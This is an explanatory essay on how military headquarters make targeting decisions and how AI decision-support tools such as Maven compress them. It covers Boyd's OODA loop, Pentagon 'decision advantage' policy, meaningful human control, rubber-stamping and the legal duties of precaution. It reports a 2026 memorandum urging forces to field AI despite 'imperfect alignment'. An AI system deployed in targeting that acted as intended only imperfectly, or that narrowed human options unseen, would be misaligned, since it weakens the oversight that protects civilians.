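# Military command decisions under time pressure, and what AI-enabled speed does to them

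## How military decisions are made and where the time goes

Military command decisions are the choices officers make in directing armed forces, such as whether to fire on an approaching aircraft or which bridges to bomb tomorrow. Commanders make them with incomplete information, against opponents who try to mislead them, and often sooner than they would like. In recent years several armed forces have given their headquarters software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, draft plans and rank threats. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, traces its spread from a first, not very successful Army trial in August 2020 to licences at every US combatant command by early 2026. Ukraine and Israel have adopted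 systems of their own, and China is experimenting.

People disagree about how AI-enabled speed affects a commander's judgement. The effect depends largely on which part of the work AI speeds up, because a headquarters spends most of its time on tasks other than deciding.

### Commanders, staffs and delegated authority

Command and control (C2) means the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs forces. In the U.S. Army's C2 manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), the commander is the central figure, who assesses the situation, decides, and answers for the result. Staff officers support the commander by collecting reports, keeping running estimates of the situation, making recommendations and turning decisions into orders. Much of what they produce is courses of action (COAs), which are worked-out options for carrying out a mission that the commander can approve, change or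 reject. The staff receive information and plan in a command post, but the commander is often elsewhere, visiting subordinates or asleep. The manual advises commanders to plan their sleep and let a deputy make decisions during it, because tired people judge badly.

No one can keep up with all the decisions a battle demands, and delegation was the usual remedy long before software. The U.S. Army and most other Western armies aspire to a form of delegation called mission command. The commander states the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist at its end (the "commander's intent"), and subordinates choose the means. When orders no longer fit the facts, an opportunity is passing and headquarters is out of reach, subordinates must depart from their orders while staying within that intent. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*,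 an article on AI and mission command, Prussian generals developed the method mainly because nineteenth-century distances and speeds had made it unworkable to direct a battle centrally. Some operations still need tight control, such as air assaults, which require exact timing between units. The U.S. Army holds that commanders remain responsible when they delegate authority.

Rules of engagement are directives that limit delegated force by stating when, and under what restrictions, forces may fight. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference work for American military lawyers, describes them as commanders' tools for regulating force and derives them from law, political objectives and the limits of the mission. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) says in its handbook that such rules may never permit more than the law does and often permit less. A pilot may therefore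 have a lawful target in view and still lack permission to attack it.

How long it takes to get that permission depends partly on who can give it, because each level of command adds at least one conversation. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, aircrew on a planned mission normally have the authority to strike before they take off. They may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft to strike a target that turns up during the day. Certain sensitive targets require approval from someone above the joint force commander.

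### Four time scales

The time available differs by a factor of thousands from one kind of decision to another.

| Situation | Time available | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Seconds to minutes | Speed and distance of the incoming aircraft or missile |
| Nuclear warning | Minutes | Missile flight time, less the time to detect, confirm and transmit orders |
| Fleeting target | Minutes to hours | How long the target stays exposed |
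| Planned air strike | About 72 hours | The work of matching targets, weapons, aircraft and crews |

A simple calculation illustrates the first row. A missile flying a few metres above the sea crosses a warship's radar horizon at somewhat under 30 kilometres. At just below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about a minute and a half. In that time the crew must detect it, identify it and get an interceptor out to meet it. For nuclear attack, *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual interval from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. A head of government has only the time left after the warning system and the advisers have done their work.

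The last row has a different character, since no enemy imposes the 72 hours. They are the length of the US joint air tasking cycle, the routine by which an air headquarters produces each day's orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out the standard timetable, counting back from the start of the day on which the aircraft fly:

- From 72 to 60 hours before, planners turn the senior commander's guidance into a directive.
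- From 60 to 36 hours before, staffs develop and nominate targets and agree on a single prioritised list.
- From 48 to 18 hours before, overlapping with the previous stage, they choose a weapon for each target (soldiers call this "weaponeering") and allocate aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers.
- From 18 to 12 hours before, they write and send out the air tasking order, which fixes call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling points and times over target.

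Units have the remaining 12 hours for their own detailed planning. Since the order covers a 24-hour flying day, three or four days pass between the guidance and the strike. The U.S. Air Force puts the preparation at 72 to 96 hours and notes that about five daily orders are usually in progress at once. A new order still comes out every day, so the long cycle does little to limit the number of strikes, but it does limit how fast a headquarters can change its plans. The CSET paper gives a firsthand account of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly losing patience at having to wait days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had just become urgent.

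Clerical work takes up a good deal of the three days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have recently built the target list in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies that different commands struggle to reconcile. If analysts move a building to the no-strike list while another office is still working from yesterday's version, aircraft may bomb it. Allocation is also slow, because moving one aircraft to a new target affects the tanker plan, the escorts and the aircraft's original target, and each of those changes forces others. A dissertation from the Air Force Institute of Technology implies that this stage alone takes 12 to 18 hours.

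A faster process, dynamic targeting, covers targets that nobody planned for. It relies on the few aircraft that headquarters holds on alert or can divert, so it cannot handle dozens of changes at once.

### One target, step by step

The targeting cycle, which officers also call the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to assessing the strike. *JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint manual on targeting, divides the dynamic version into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It might begin when a surveillance aircraft picks up a vehicle that could be a mobile missile launcher.

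*Find* is the search step, in which analysts compare each detection with what the commander has told them to look for. They may pursue it at once, leave it to the planned cycle, keep watching it, or discard it and perhaps add it to the no-strike list.

*Fix* combines search with checking. Operators point more sensors at the vehicle to confirm what it is and exactly where. They also estimate how long it will remain open to attack, and that estimate becomes the deadline for everyone who handles the case afterwards.

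In the *track* step, operators keep searching so that they don't lose the target they have found. If the launcher drives under a bridge and they lose it, they have to fix its location again, and possibly find it again first.

The *target* step combines checking, coordination and judgement. Staff officers first check that the launcher meets the commander's guidance, that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow the attack, and that no restriction covers the site. They also estimate the likely harm to civilians from each weapon they might use. They then coordinate the attack by finding an aircraft with a suitable weapon and making sure that friendly troops, other aircraft and allied units are clear of the area. Finally, someone with authority judges whether destroying the launcher justifies the expected harm, whether it is worth abandoning another mission, and whether to approve the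 attack now or wait.

The *engage* step is mostly coordination. The crew has to receive the order and understand it. Checking continues until the weapon is released, because the vehicle's surroundings may change or it may turn out to have been misidentified.

*Assess* is checking, with some judgement at the end. Analysts look for the impact, make a first estimate of the damage and may recommend a second attack.

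The manual groups the six steps more coarsely. It describes find, fix, track and assess as heavy on intelligence and surveillance, and target and engage as heavy on labour, forces and decision-making. The U.S. Air Force observes that the target step can be the longest because it involves so many requirements. Software that speeds up only the first three steps will therefore send more candidates to the fourth, the target step. Unless the staff there grows or finds faster ways to check them, each candidate will get less attention.

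Armed forces already have ways to shorten the cycle without AI. Staffs run steps in parallel, and an armed drone can find a target and attack it with much less coordination. Above all, *JP 3-60* advises commanders to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance, by stating which targets matter most and how much risk to civilians and to their own troops they will accept. Commanders then make some of the judgements days earlier, under less pressure but without the facts of the particular case. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that haste leaves less time to consider fuse settings and the direction of attack, means using whatever munitions are already on the aircraft instead of the best ones, and reduces protection for the crew.

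### Decision-support systems and supervised weapons

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that gathers information, ranks it or proposes options, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define AI-enabled DSSs by six functions.

1. *Ingest*: it takes in sensor data, imagery, reports, weather, supply figures and even social media, and links them in one store of knowledge.
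2. *Generate*: it produces information to suit the user's job. An air defender gets a list of possible threats and the units able to intercept them, while a supply officer sees which batteries will soon run out of shells.
3. *Enable*: users can build their own displays and rearrange the order of work.
4. *Automate*: it carries out routine steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending orders.
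5. *Share*: it passes the common picture to other authorised users, filtered by classification and need.
6. *Interface*: it exchanges data directly with older systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

Most of these functions involve search, coordination and paperwork, which helps explain how 20 soldiers with Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The second function comes closest to judgement, since a ranked list already reflects a view of what matters. The fourth comes closest to the use of force, because once a person approves, Maven can send the target data and the fire order to the artillery.

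According to Amoroso and colleagues, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation without further human intervention, while the user of a decision support system (DSS) has, by design, the power to accept, revise or reject what it offers. Some weapons are near the border between the two, such as the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis, in service since the 1980s. Once their operators switch on automatic mode, these systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own, while the operators supervise and intervene if they see something wrong.

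If a person does nothing before time runs out, an attack that needs approval through a DSS does not go ahead, while a weapon in automatic mode attacks anyway. In theory this makes the DSS safer. In practice that depends on how carefully the officer reviews each attack before approving it, and a tired officer with a long queue may approve almost automatically.

### Where the pressure comes from, and how to judge a decision

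Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time pressure. It is inherent when events set the deadline, as a missile's flight time does, and induced when one's own side sets it. Their example of induced pressure is superiors who press staff to keep pace with a machine's output. One way to tell the two apart is to ask who could lift the deadline. A commander who has demanded a certain number of targets a day can withdraw that demand, but cannot slow an incoming missile.

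Real cases mix inherent and induced time pressure. The launcher's limited exposure is inherent, but if headquarters spends half of that time waiting for a signature, it causes part of the final rush itself. Competition between armed forces is harder to classify. An officer whose enemy has bought faster machines faces a real deadline, but governments on both sides created it through their purchases. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a pause or a lower quota can relieve induced pressure but may be fatal when the pressure is inherent.

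A second distinction is between the quality of a decision and its outcome. Quality is the soundness of the process, given what the commander knew and how much time there was. The outcome also depends on luck and the enemy, so careful commanders will sometimes preside over disasters. In one manual, the U.S. Army similarly distinguishes accepting risk from gambling. A commander who risks the force without reasonable information about the outcome is gambling, even if the attack succeeds. The Army also warns against waiting for perfect intelligence, since the delay may itself add to the danger. Some uncertainty, such as what the enemy will do, will never go away, according to a 2025 CSET report on decision support.

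This makes the evidence about AI harder to interpret. A count of targets struck per day doesn't show whether anyone checked the no-strike list, and a single terrible strike doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence would include what the officers knew, how long they had, which alternatives they considered and whether they could have refused.

Military staffs still have to choose how to use the time a faster tool saves. Writing about ammunition supply, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a staff whose software drafts a plan in minutes can respond sooner, or can spend longer reviewing the plan and exploring others. There are three views of what AI-enabled speed does to command. Advocates of "decision advantage" draw on the American pilot John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They argue that the side that decides and acts sooner and better will usually win,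 and that AI therefore strengthens command. Critics answer that when time is compressed, people approve what they have had no chance to examine, so human control is only nominal. Others think commanders could use machines to speed up searching and paperwork, and spend the time saved on deliberation.

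## The case for deciding faster than the enemy

The modern argument for speed comes largely from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who taught fighter tactics and studied military history in retirement. He presented it in slide briefings, which he revised constantly and never published himself. The Air Force's university press published them in 2018 as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. By then the US Marine Corps had built much of its doctrine on his ideas. Brian Price writes in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) also underpins the Pentagon's plans for linking command and control across all its forces.

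### Boyd's argument

Boyd started from air combat in Korea, where American F-86 fighters met Soviet-built MiG-15s. Ed Beakley, a veteran and student of Boyd's work, explains in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* that the F-86's bubble canopy let its pilot see an attacker behind him sooner, and that the aircraft rolled faster than the MiG. The F-86 pilot could turn into the MiG and then reverse, leaving the MiG pilot pointing the wrong way. Boyd called such a sudden change a "fast transient", and concluded that the way to win was to operate at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, to get inside the enemy's loop.

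The same thing can happen to a headquarters. Suppose a division attacks towards a bridge. The defending staff need six hours to notice the attack, agree on what it means and get their reserve moving, while the attackers need two hours to change direction. By the time the reserve sets off for the bridge, the attackers have turned towards a ford upstream. The defenders must now work out a new situation with their troops in the wrong place and contradictory reports, so their next decision will probably take longer than six hours. Boyd described this as compressing one's own time while stretching out the enemy's. In a footnote to its manual *Warfighting*, the Marine Corps credits him with the claim that the faster side's advantage grows with every cycle. Kratman, a critic, quotes the footnote in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*. Boyd wanted enemy commanders to collapse mentally, over-reacting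 and under-reacting because they could no longer form a picture that matched events.

This argument depends mostly on orientation, by which Boyd meant how people make sense of what they observe, using their upbringing, culture, past experience and new information. He called it the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. If the attackers have misread the map and there is no ford, their two-hour cycle only gets them to the wrong place sooner. Boyd also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and finally chaos on one's own side.

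Boyd also thought that useful speed comes from shared experience, which gives commanders and subordinates similar pictures of a situation, so they need few explicit orders. One of his examples was the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent most of the June 1967 war at his units' command posts or flying between them, because he saw "no alternative to looking into a subordinate's eyes". Boyd complained that after failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, the institutional response was more sensors, more computers and more displays, all tied into one giant system. Anyone who cites him in support of AI has to explain why the same complaint doesn't apply.

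Boyd's historical evidence is open to dispute. Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* recounts how, in the early 1980s, the Army historian Roger Spiller challenged his analysis of the Korean air war. Stephen Robinson's book *The Blind Strategist*, reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that Boyd's military history in general was poorly researched. The reasoning about stale pictures can hold without a few of his examples, but it then needs other evidence.

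### Is there a loop at all?

Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer quoted in *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020), thinks the idea of a decision cycle is mistaken. A division apparently takes 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so its loop should last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr explains this by arguing that armies observe, orient and act continuously but make decisions only now and then, which would mean there is no cycle for an enemy to get inside. He also found almost no sign of repeated cycles in the biographies of fighter aces, who acted quickly on a largely intuitive grasp of the situation.

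Richards answers with the only sketch of the loop that Boyd ever drew, part of his late work in the mid-1990s. It puts orientation at the centre instead of arranging the steps in a circle, and links it directly to action, so that people can do most things without a separate decision. Storr's fast-reacting divisions fit that picture well. Beakley makes a similar reply about the aces, arguing that a trained pilot has done nearly all his orientation before takeoff. Seeing the enemy aircraft completes it, so the four parts of the loop happen almost at once.

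This preserves the importance of orientation, but Richards goes too far when he writes that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for going through a loop more quickly. Boyd's main briefing recommends a faster tempo "in order to win" and refers to the adversary's "time cycle or loop". Even a sympathetic account, Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, acknowledges that Boyd was still describing a linear sequence in 1989. The Marine Corps footnote reflects this earlier theory, which was weaker than his later one.

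In the later version, tempo is relative to the enemy's and deliberately varied. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings, says that what Boyd meant by rapidity includes knowing when to slow down. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) quotes a defence of Boyd that puts relative tempo and variety of rhythm above absolute speed. Richards notes that fighters in insurgencies commonly slow operations down on purpose, taking longer to decide in order to create better conditions for acting later.

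In *The Changing Character of Command*, Storr also argues for faster command, with smaller headquarters, quicker orders and fewer people involved in planning. Coordination and paperwork take up so much of a staff's time that cutting some of this work, as he proposes, is an alternative to giving it to AI.

### The modern case

Advocates today begin by arguing that satellites, drones and intercepted signals produce more data than a staff can read, and that some of the unread data would have changed a decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe that mistakes and missed opportunities persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. The mistakes they cite include NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz. Software can search for patterns without fatigue or fear. On this view, commanders need speed as well as accuracy, because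 a correct warning is useless if it arrives after the strike.

Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already move too fast for unaided human thought, and that advantage is shifting to forces that can act coherently at computer speed. A commander who keeps to the old pace falls behind if the enemy automates.

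The advantage of speed is clearest against fleeting targets. Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for a time *T*, a drone is equally likely to spot it at any moment of its stay, and the attacker needs a time *d* from sighting to impact. The chance that the launcher is still there when the weapon lands is 1 − *d*/*T*, or zero if *d* is longer than *T*.

| Time from sighting to impact | Launcher stays 4 hours | Launcher stays 15 minutes |
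|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 25% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 96% | 33% |
| 10 seconds | over 99% | 99% |

Against the slower launcher, nearly all the benefit comes from getting the delay down to ten minutes, and cutting it further to seconds adds about four percentage points. Against the faster one, those last minutes decide most cases. The value of speed therefore depends on how long the enemy stays exposed, which is why advocates worry so much about opponents who are speeding up too. (The ten-second row is unrealistic for most weapons, since the flight alone takes longer.)

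The moral argument for speed is that people die when decisions come too late. A launcher that escapes at noon may fire on a town that night. Investigators can often identify the victims of a mistaken strike, but they can rarely say who would have lived if a strike had been made in time. Deaths from delay are therefore easy to overlook and just as easy to exaggerate.

The modern case differs from Boyd's on orientation. Annett expects machines to take over more of it, and wants commanders to supervise them more or less closely as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. But James Johnson, in an article on automating the OODA loop, uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to argue that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important, because strategic decisions depend on judgements about a changing environment. Both could be right about different tasks, since recognising a tank in a photograph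 is a narrower problem than working out why the tank is there.

### What the Pentagon has committed itself to

"Decision advantage" became the organising aim of American policy in the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). The Department defined it as a competitive condition with five outcomes:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace
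- adaptive planning and use of forces
- fast, precise and resilient kill chains
- resilient supply
- efficient business operations

Only one of the five explicitly mentions speed, alongside precision. The strategy repeats the phrase "better decisions faster", places "Responsible AI" at the top of a pyramid of needs, and requires sound testing. It also accepts some risk and, because nobody can forecast every problem, proposes to manage that risk through continuous deployment and learning.

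The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, went considerably further in an AI strategy memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how far a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. On that reading, Hegseth was telling the armed forces to field systems that may not fully behave as intended.

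To put this into practice, his orders require the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and must weigh risks as if the country were at war. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

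Most of this concerns how fast the Department buys and installs AI, not how fast a commander decides. Two parts involve both kinds of speed. A project called Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Hegseth has demanded monthly figures on operational cycle time. The case for faster procurement is reasonable, since troops with years-old software may lose to troops with better tools. But Boyd's argument about a confused enemy doesn't justify less testing. According to Hammond, Boyd attacked the Pentagon both for taking more than 20 years to acquire weapons and for choosing them without competitive trials. Boyd's theory also predicts a problem with frequent replacement. Officers learn where a tool fails by using it, and a new model every few months may leave them with less of that experience.

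Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made a version of this argument on 11 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. In a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is close to Boyd's formula. He said processes that had taken hours or sometimes days now took seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Cooper did not name the systems or say how long those final decisions took. His figures therefore cover the work that comes before a decision, and do not show whether commanders used the saved hours to think or to strike more targets.

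Some American veterans accept the technology but doubt the emphasis on it. In a July 2026 article in Air Force Times, the retired Army officer John Spencer called the all-seeing eye "a myth", and the former Navy SEAL commander Jon Macaskill warned that a leader's picture of a situation can stop matching reality within minutes.

### Allies and China

NATO defines tempo as "the rate of military action relative to the enemy", which agrees with Boyd's later view that only relative speed counts. Writing from within the alliance is more cautious than Hegseth's memorandum. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) argues that faster processing may only hasten a bad decision if the information is poor or the orientation flawed, and that a force that has lost its balance may need to stop and recover. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, published by the Joint Air Power Competence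 Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited institute, similarly argues that a side that races through its own loop may lose touch with what the enemy is doing, and would do better to act at the moment of greatest relative advantage. These professional essays do not commit any government, but they show that officers can want AI in headquarters without accepting that speed wins.

There is less evidence on China. The Department of Defense wrote in its 2023 strategy that China and other competitors had widely announced that they intended to field AI for military advantage. This is a rival's summary of plans to adopt AI. It does not establish that Chinese commanders expect faster decisions to paralyse an enemy, or that they would accept the same risks to decide faster.

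### The facts the case needs

The case for speed depends on factual claims that may hold in one kind of operation and fail in another:

1. **Deciding is the slow step.** A decision made in seconds achieves little if the aircraft is hours away. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect Army artillery with faster targeting to run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up as well.
2. **Faster work is accurate enough.** Trials of AI planning tools can test this, provided that they score the quality of plans as well as the time taken.
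3. **Commanders still understand the situation.** If software does the interpreting, an officer may have a current picture without knowing what it leaves out.
4. **The enemy needs to react.** Tempo confuses an opponent who is trying to keep up. It has less effect on one who is following a fixed plan, hiding or waiting for the other side to tire.
5. **Opponents are gaining usable speed.** Announcements and purchases are weak evidence of this, because a badly integrated system may slow a headquarters down.
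6. **Delay costs more than the additional errors.** The balance differs between a warship under missile attack, where waiting may sink the ship, and a planned strike on a building, where another hour may cost nothing.

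## The case that compressed time empties human control

Critics of AI-enabled speed usually accept that the software saves hours. They object that an officer with seconds to approve what a machine has found, ranked and packaged no longer decides anything. Most of this argument comes from lawyers and humanitarian organisations, but a serving American officer has made one of the sharpest versions of it.

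### Meaningful human control

Critics apply a standard called meaningful human control, under which a use of force counts as a person's decision only if that person had enough information, enough time and the power to refuse. The idea took shape in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 contrasted meaningful control with perfunctory control, in which a person presses a button without being able to judge the effects.

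Decision-support systems attracted less concern because a person always took the last step. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that these systems do more than assist. They examine systems that Israel's armed forces have reportedly used since October 2023, and argue that software now helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

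Amoroso and colleagues propose a test for decision support systems (DSS), which they call extended meaningful human control. Someone using a DSS must be able to assess whether it has read its sensor data correctly, form a considered view of its recommendation, estimate what would happen if forces acted on it, and filter out bad advice. They want a person involved to catch the machine's failures, answer for the result, and exercise moral agency. With a DSS, they think catching failures matters most. A reviewer who has no way to spot a mistake can't guard against it, even if the procedure requires a review. Many commanders would have struggled to pass this test before AI, because they too relied on reports they couldn't check themselves.

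### The legal duties that take time

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and monitors how armed forces follow it, holds that the law's ordinary rules cover AI. It names three in particular.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so they have to find out what a building is for and who uses it.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula converts civilian harm into military advantage. For some years the United States set limits on expected civilian deaths, above which an officer needed approval from higher up. Critics think that people come to treat such a limit as the acceptable toll, rather than as the trigger for referral it was meant to be. *The erosion of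 humane judgement in targeting* (2026) extends that worry to AI, arguing that over-reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgement that a lawful assessment needs.

*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military.

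The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions spells out these duties. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept distinction and proportionality as binding custom.

Suppose software flags a warehouse as a rocket depot. An officer can look at its image in a few seconds, but needs longer to learn how old that image is, whether displaced families sleep in the warehouse, whether a smaller bomb would be enough, and whether the street is emptier at four in the morning. Software could speed up several of these checks, but someone still has to weigh the answers.

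A lawful attack may still be foolish. According to an October 2026 War on the Rocks essay on oversight, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser address whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser address whether they should. In the essay's example, an enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site. The lawyers are satisfied, but the commander is in contact with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and striking him would almost certainly end the talks. He is also about to move to an unknown address, so the officer in charge has to weigh considerations that have no common measure before the commander leaves.

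### The machine selects what the officer sees

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, thinks control can be lost before any review begins. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert 2026) describes a screen on which software highlights one building while aircraft have minutes of fuel left. The commander can approve or refuse that building, but other targets, other explanations of the heat signature and reasons for waiting are already out of consideration.

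Talbert separates the triage trap from automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine prefers, while an officer in the triage trap sees only one target. Telling people to be sceptical may help with automation bias, but it does little for someone who doesn't know what is missing.

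Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was watching hotel cameras for a man who left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. Nothing malfunctioned, but the software ranked that camera below others with more confident matches. An analyst found the man by rewinding the footage by hand and noticing an uneven walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, not as proof. It also shows that a person with time and access to the raw footage can find what the software ranked low.

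One objection is that staffs have always filtered commanders' options. A general in 1991 saw three courses of action because a colonel had discarded the rest. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, accordingly makes a milder claim than Talbert, that machine processing shapes human agency without displacing it. But a general can ask a colonel what he discarded and why, whereas with software this is possible only if its designers kept the discarded options and made them easy to find. An opponent who learns what a widely used model misses can also exploit that gap in every headquarters that uses it.

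### More candidates, less time for each

The ICRC said in a June 2026 statement, *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war*, that AI sometimes reduces the time available to verify targets or assess proportionality. For example, suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day and a proper check takes an hour. Together they can check 240 candidate targets a day. Assume also that 5 per cent of candidates are wrong, that a proper check always catches the error, and that reviewers who can't check everything choose at random.

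| Candidates per day | Properly checked | Wrong candidates | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 50 | 12 | 38 |

The error rate among candidates is the same in both rows. All the missed errors come from approving targets that nobody had time to check. A command could avoid them by not approving the 760 unchecked candidates, so volume empties human control only when someone insists on processing every candidate.

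The War on the Rocks essay makes the same point with a figure from the war between the United States and Iran. Commentators widely cite a tempo of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, which works out to roughly 86 seconds per decision. But each review would have been that short only if one officer approved every strike in turn. Ten officers working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per strike, and staffs may have prepared many of the targets long before.

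### Agreeing costs less than checking

Even an officer with a few minutes to spare has reasons not to use them. Talbert writes that approval becomes the default if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. He considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

Amoroso and colleagues explain why checking a system's output properly takes time. Testing may establish that a system is right 98 per cent of the time, but it can't show whether the system is wrong in the present case. Machines also make some errors that no person would, so an experienced officer may not know where to look for them. And if a neural network gives no intelligible reason for its output, the reviewer has to work out from other evidence whether the output is right. These checks may take up all the time the software saved.

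Overriding a system also carries more personal risk than following it. Amoroso and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that officials who override a system will take the blame if the override goes wrong, while those who go along with it can blame the machine. An officer who rejects a correct warning may lose their career. The ICRC described the likely result in its September 2025 statement to the UN Security Council, *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, warning that speed and scale, made worse by automation bias, might lead to "simple rubber-stamping". How often people follow wrong advice is a question for experiments.

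### Responsibility without knowledge

The officer who approved the strike remains answerable for it. But the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and here most of it came from the machine. If the warehouse was a shelter, investigators must either blame an officer who had no realistic way of knowing, or accept that the officer acted reasonably and perhaps blame nobody. Critics object to both outcomes because the officer's signature is meant to make someone fairly accountable for the strike, and neither outcome achieves that.

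Some responsibility can move up to whoever bought the system, set the pace or ignored its test results, but that requires records. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. The War on the Rocks essay warns that software that nominates targets in ways no one can trace would prevent this kind of learning. The records may already be inadequate. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, reports that when questioned about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in the strikes.

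### The September 2026 hearing

These arguments reached Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and mentioned growing concern about the erosion of meaningful human control. The five witnesses included Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) summarised the warning from witnesses that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions.

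Critics who agree on that disagree about what to do. In June, Klasing's organisation published Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), whose signatories want companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain altogether. The ICRC does not want to end all military uses of AI. According to the Egyptian site Elbalad News, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council in November that states should agree on binding rules, and that every attack needs human judgement even if a system can apply the law accurately. Her claim about human judgement is a moral position that no trial of a machine's accuracy could refute, whereas better software or more reviewers could in principle answer the argument based on rushed reviews.

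### What was feasible, and compared with whom

Defenders of the technology reply that the law requires only feasible precautions. Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer with 90 seconds before a launcher fires on a town has no duty to carry out a check that takes an hour, and a court should not judge the decision by what was learned afterwards.

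This is a good answer when the enemy sets the deadline, and Talbert himself accepts that missile defence and the interception of drone swarms may need machines to act faster than people can. The answer is much weaker when the deadline comes from one's own headquarters. Both those who plan an attack and those who approve it must take precautions, so a commander who demands 1,000 targets a day can hardly claim that there was no time to check them.

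Defenders also point out that people without AI make terrible mistakes. In Kabul in 2021, analysts followed the wrong car for hours before the strike that killed ten civilians, so having more time did not prevent the error. Proponents hope that AI will reduce such errors and limit civilian harm, though according to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, the evidence from recent conflicts is hard to reconcile with that hope. The ICRC is sceptical because promoters once advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. Those examples are reasons for caution, but they don't show how a particular targeting tool compares with a tired analyst. The ICRC also cites the destruction in today's most technologically advanced wars, but this doesn't separate the effect of software from that of the orders commanders gave.

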